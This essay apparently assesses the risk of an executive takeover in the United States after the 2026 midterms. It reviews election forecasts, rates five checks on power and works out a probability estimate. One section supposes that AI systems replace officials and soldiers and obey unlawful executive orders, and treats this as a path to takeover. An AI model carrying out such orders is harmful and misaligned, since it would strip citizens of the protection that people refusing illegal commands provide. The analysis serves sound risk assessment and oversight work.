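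A leader's threats are evidence of what he might want to do, not of what he can do. Trump has said "we shouldn't even have an election" and that he "should have" had the National Guard seize voting machines after the 2020 vote, according to States United's *Survey* (2026). These remarks justify a somewhat higher estimate of the risk, though politicians also exaggerate and joke. Whether he could carry out a threat depends on how many people it would require, who would have to obey, and who could stop it.

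Before the midterms, the election law scholar Justin Levitt calculated how many people it would take to send agents to every polling place in the country (*I've been studying election integrity for 26 years*, 2026). There are almost 100,000 polling places, so sending 12 agents to each would take 1.2 million people. The 5,000 Guard members in Washington at the summer peak could have covered only about 400. The calculation is less reassuring for an election that depends on one close state.

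People can seem to disagree about this risk when they are answering different questions. Improve the News' *Will any branch of the US armed forces* quotes two predictions from September 2025. J.B. Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, said Trump would like to stop the 2026 elections or take control of them. Joyce Vance, a former federal prosecutor, said Trump would not be able to deploy federal troops at polling places. Pritzker was talking mainly about intentions and Vance about capacity, so they could both have been right.

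A threat can do harm even if nobody carries it out. Ben Hovland, whom Trump had dismissed from the federal Election Assistance Commission, worried that confusion would make people stay home. A threat should therefore count once as evidence of intention, and again if it measurably keeps voters or officials from acting.

### What the midterm forecasts got right

A warning can prevent the event it predicts. If officials hear that agents may seize ballots and prepare so well that nobody tries, the people who gave the warning will look foolish. But anyone who made a bad forecast can also claim afterwards that the warning prevented the event. The 2026 midterms show how hard it is to tell whether a warning worked or was wrong from the start.

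Democrats in Congress and election officials prepared extensively for possible interference in the midterms. Staff on a Senate Democratic task force had a list of roughly 100 possible threats, according to OPB's *How Democrats in Congress are preparing for Trump midterm election interference* (2026). Election officials drafted legal papers with blanks to fill in and rehearsed their response to federal intervention, according to Votebeat's *Election officials across the country prepare to fight potential Trump administration intervention* (2026).

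Forecasters differed in how alarmed they were. Rakich (2026) surveyed specialists in election law and administration between late August and late September for *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere*. They thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn an election, and they were less worried than in the spring. The sample was small and disproportionately white, male, and moderate or liberal, but the experts' main judgement proved sound. No agents disrupted polling places, though some had pressed election offices to set ballots aside.

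Political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch did worse at predicting whether prominent Republicans would deny the legitimacy of the results. They widely expected denials, but almost none of these Republicans made them in the first days. Trump did question the election's honesty on 9 November, so the experts were partly right about him. Political Wire's *A Big Win for Democracy* (2026) quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, who thinks the "doomers" were wrong but the alarmists were right to point out real dangers.

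In July, Bright Line Watch asked whether two or more losing major-party candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. The experts' adjusted forecast was 14%, Metaculus had 17%, and the median AI forecast was 37%. Losing Republicans conceded around the country, and even candidates who had built their campaigns on election denial did not question the results, according to The Week's *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims* (2026).

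This favours the lower forecasts only slightly. The experts had put the chance of the actual outcome at 86%, and the middle AI forecast was 63%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Establishing which forecaster is better would take dozens of such questions.

Before the vote, Levitt predicted a normal election and said his prediction depended partly on the officials' preparations, so nobody could accuse him of inventing that condition later. He was wrong about a detail, expecting the government to send a dozen men and a camera crew to one suburban polling place so that the film would frighten voters elsewhere. Accounts of election day mention nothing like that.

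GZERO Media's Ian Bremmer made a similar forecast for a different reason: he thought Trump lacked the ability or focus to overturn the results. If Bremmer is right, the election would have gone ahead even with less preparation. If officials' plans made the difference, relaxing before 2028 would be dangerous. The quiet election day fits both explanations. If agents had appeared only in counties that had not prepared, that might have shown that preparation mattered, but they appeared nowhere. Internal documents or testimony about an abandoned plan would be better evidence.

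Forecasters can make future warnings easier to judge by giving two probabilities, one if officials prepare and one if they don't. They should also forecast attempts separately from their success. The administration did sue and threaten election officials, so people were right to predict attempts but wrong if they predicted that those attempts would decide the election. Bright Line Watch already asks about attempts and success separately. In July, experts gave a new federal investigation or prosecution of a leading Democrat in 2027 or 2028 a 79% chance of leading to charges but only a 7% chance of leading to a conviction by the end of 2030. A failed prosecution could still take up years of the target's life and a great deal of their money.

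### The United States in December 2026

The table rates each check as working, weakened or failed.

| Check | Rating | Strongest evidence of danger | Strongest evidence against | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Working, under strain | Hegseth dismissed the top Army and Air Force lawyers; troops may stay in Washington until 2029 | The Guard left three cities after the Supreme Court ruled; no troops went to polling places | Whether units would refuse a plainly illegal order |
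| Administration | Weakened | The president can dismiss about 12,000 people at will, three times as many as before | Courts have blocked some dismissals; people still do most of the work | Who can change the instructions of agencies' AI systems, and why officials lose their jobs |
| Surveillance | Weakened | Agencies merged databases, and officials targeted foreign students and academics over political speech | Judges suspended the sharing of tax addresses and struck down the voter-roll project | Audit and prosecution rates by political affiliation |
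| Removal | Working | ICE violated 96 court orders in Minnesota, by one judge's count; the administration withheld money Congress had approved | The ruling party lost both chambers and its candidates conceded | Whether the party would give up the presidency |
| Control of the AI | Weakened | The government punished Anthropic for refusing contract terms | Several suppliers compete, and a judge set aside the broader penalty | What other suppliers agreed to, and how government versions of their models behave |

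None of the five has failed. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) reports broadly similar findings for July to October, with one area stable, five under pressure and two of serious concern.

Some events are both reassuring and worrying signals. The FBI fired two analysts in Atlanta for refusing to take part in the investigation that led to its seizure of 2020 ballots, according to The Daily Beast's *FBI Agents Reveal Nightmare Election Day Fear*. The analysts' refusal is evidence that officials can still say no, but firing them gives their colleagues a reason to comply, and the FBI seized the ballots without their help.

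The ratings can be turned into a rough estimate. The starting figure for the United States, before the events of 2025, was about 5% over ten years, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose the evidence of danger on each of the five checks doubles the odds. If the five were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 32. But a president who wanted only tighter control of the executive branch would have done many of the same things, so most of the evidence shares a cause. If the first check doubles the odds and each of the other four multiplies them by only 1.2, the odds rise about fourfold.

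The midterms lower the estimate. A ratio of one fifth would be too generous, because the presidency was not at stake and Trump later questioned the result, so one third is more cautious. There is also reason to doubt that one good election means a lasting recovery. According to WYSO, Seema Shah of International IDEA told NPR that when democracies decline and recover, 90% decline again within five years.

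The result is about 7%. It would be about 4% with a ratio of one fifth for the midterms, and about 10% with a ratio of 3 instead of 2 for the first check. Treating the five checks as independent would give 36%, so the correction for overlap matters more than any single event in the table. Anyone who thinks the five checks have separate causes should explain why.

An independent estimate is close to this one. In July, Bright Line Watch's experts, on average, gave an 8% chance that by 2032 the United States would have leaders who can't be voted out and face no functional checks. That description nearly matches the definition of takeover. The experts answered before the midterms and tend to be pessimistic, so their estimate may now be too high. Only 1% of them thought the description already fit the United States, compared with 14% of the public.

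The missing data could change the estimate a lot. If researchers found that the tax agency audited Democratic donors far more often than similar Republican ones, a likelihood ratio of 5 for that finding would raise the estimate from 7% to about 27%. If they found no difference in a fair comparison, the estimate should fall.

### If AI replaced most officials and soldiers

Much of the reassuring evidence in the table consists of people doing their jobs in ways the administration disliked, so the 7% doesn't apply to a state where AI has replaced those people.

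Estimating the risk separately for that situation keeps the two dangers apart. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that within ten years AI will do most of the work of officials and soldiers and will follow the executive's orders, even unlawful ones. Suppose also that the risk of takeover would then be 30%, but would otherwise stay at 7%. The combined risk is 0.2 × 30% plus 0.8 × 7%, or about 12%. About half of that comes from a situation that does not yet exist and may never exist. If the chance of such automation were 5%, the combined risk would be about 8%.

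Neither the 20% nor the 30% is based on past cases. The calculation is useful mainly for deciding what to watch. An observer should make a new estimate when AI starts to decide audits, prosecutions or voter eligibility with no person able to refuse to carry out the decision, or when machines become able to arrest people and hold buildings. Tests of how those systems respond to unlawful orders would then matter more than the country's record from when people did those jobs.

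Without this separation, someone worried about robot armies may treat today's chatbots as evidence that a takeover has begun, and someone reassured by the midterms may conclude that nobody needs rules for military AI. Those rules are easiest to pass before any government depends on breaking them.

### What to do about each finding

The response should depend on how likely a takeover is and how much harm the response would do if the worry is mistaken. Keeping logs is worthwhile even at a 5% probability, because logs also help agencies find errors and fraud. Obstructing an elected government's lawful policies because of a 10% estimate would itself damage democracy, and in nine out of ten such cases there would have been no takeover to prevent.

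| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One early signal with a plausible innocent explanation | Journalists, legislators and researchers ask for the missing contract, log or test result, and record the answer |
| Several early signals with separate causes, while courts and elections still work | The legislature protects officials who refuse unlawful orders, requires logs that outsiders can read, and makes a second institution approve changes to consequential AI systems |
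| Researchers find biased enforcement in a fair comparison | Inspectors examine how the agency chose its targets, and courts suspend the penalties while they do |
| Agencies keep violating court orders after judges complain | Judges identify and penalise the officials responsible, and the legislature attaches conditions to the agency's money |
| The government defies a final ruling or refuses to accept a clear defeat | Officials and soldiers refuse unlawful orders, opposition parties unite, and citizens strike and protest peacefully |
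| The government obeys costly rulings, loses elections and hands over power | Observers lower the estimate and say so publicly |

For the United States, the ratings point mainly to the second row. The president can veto any bill the new Congress passes, but states, courts and AI suppliers can adopt some of the same protections without his approval. Election officials should keep their legal papers up to date for 2028, since the cost is small and nobody knows whether they helped in 2026.

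The last row is as important as the others because observers who never lower their estimates will lose the trust of people outside their own party. They will need that trust if a government refuses to leave office. Before proposing any new restriction, they should also apply the swap test to it by asking whether they would accept it with their own party in power.
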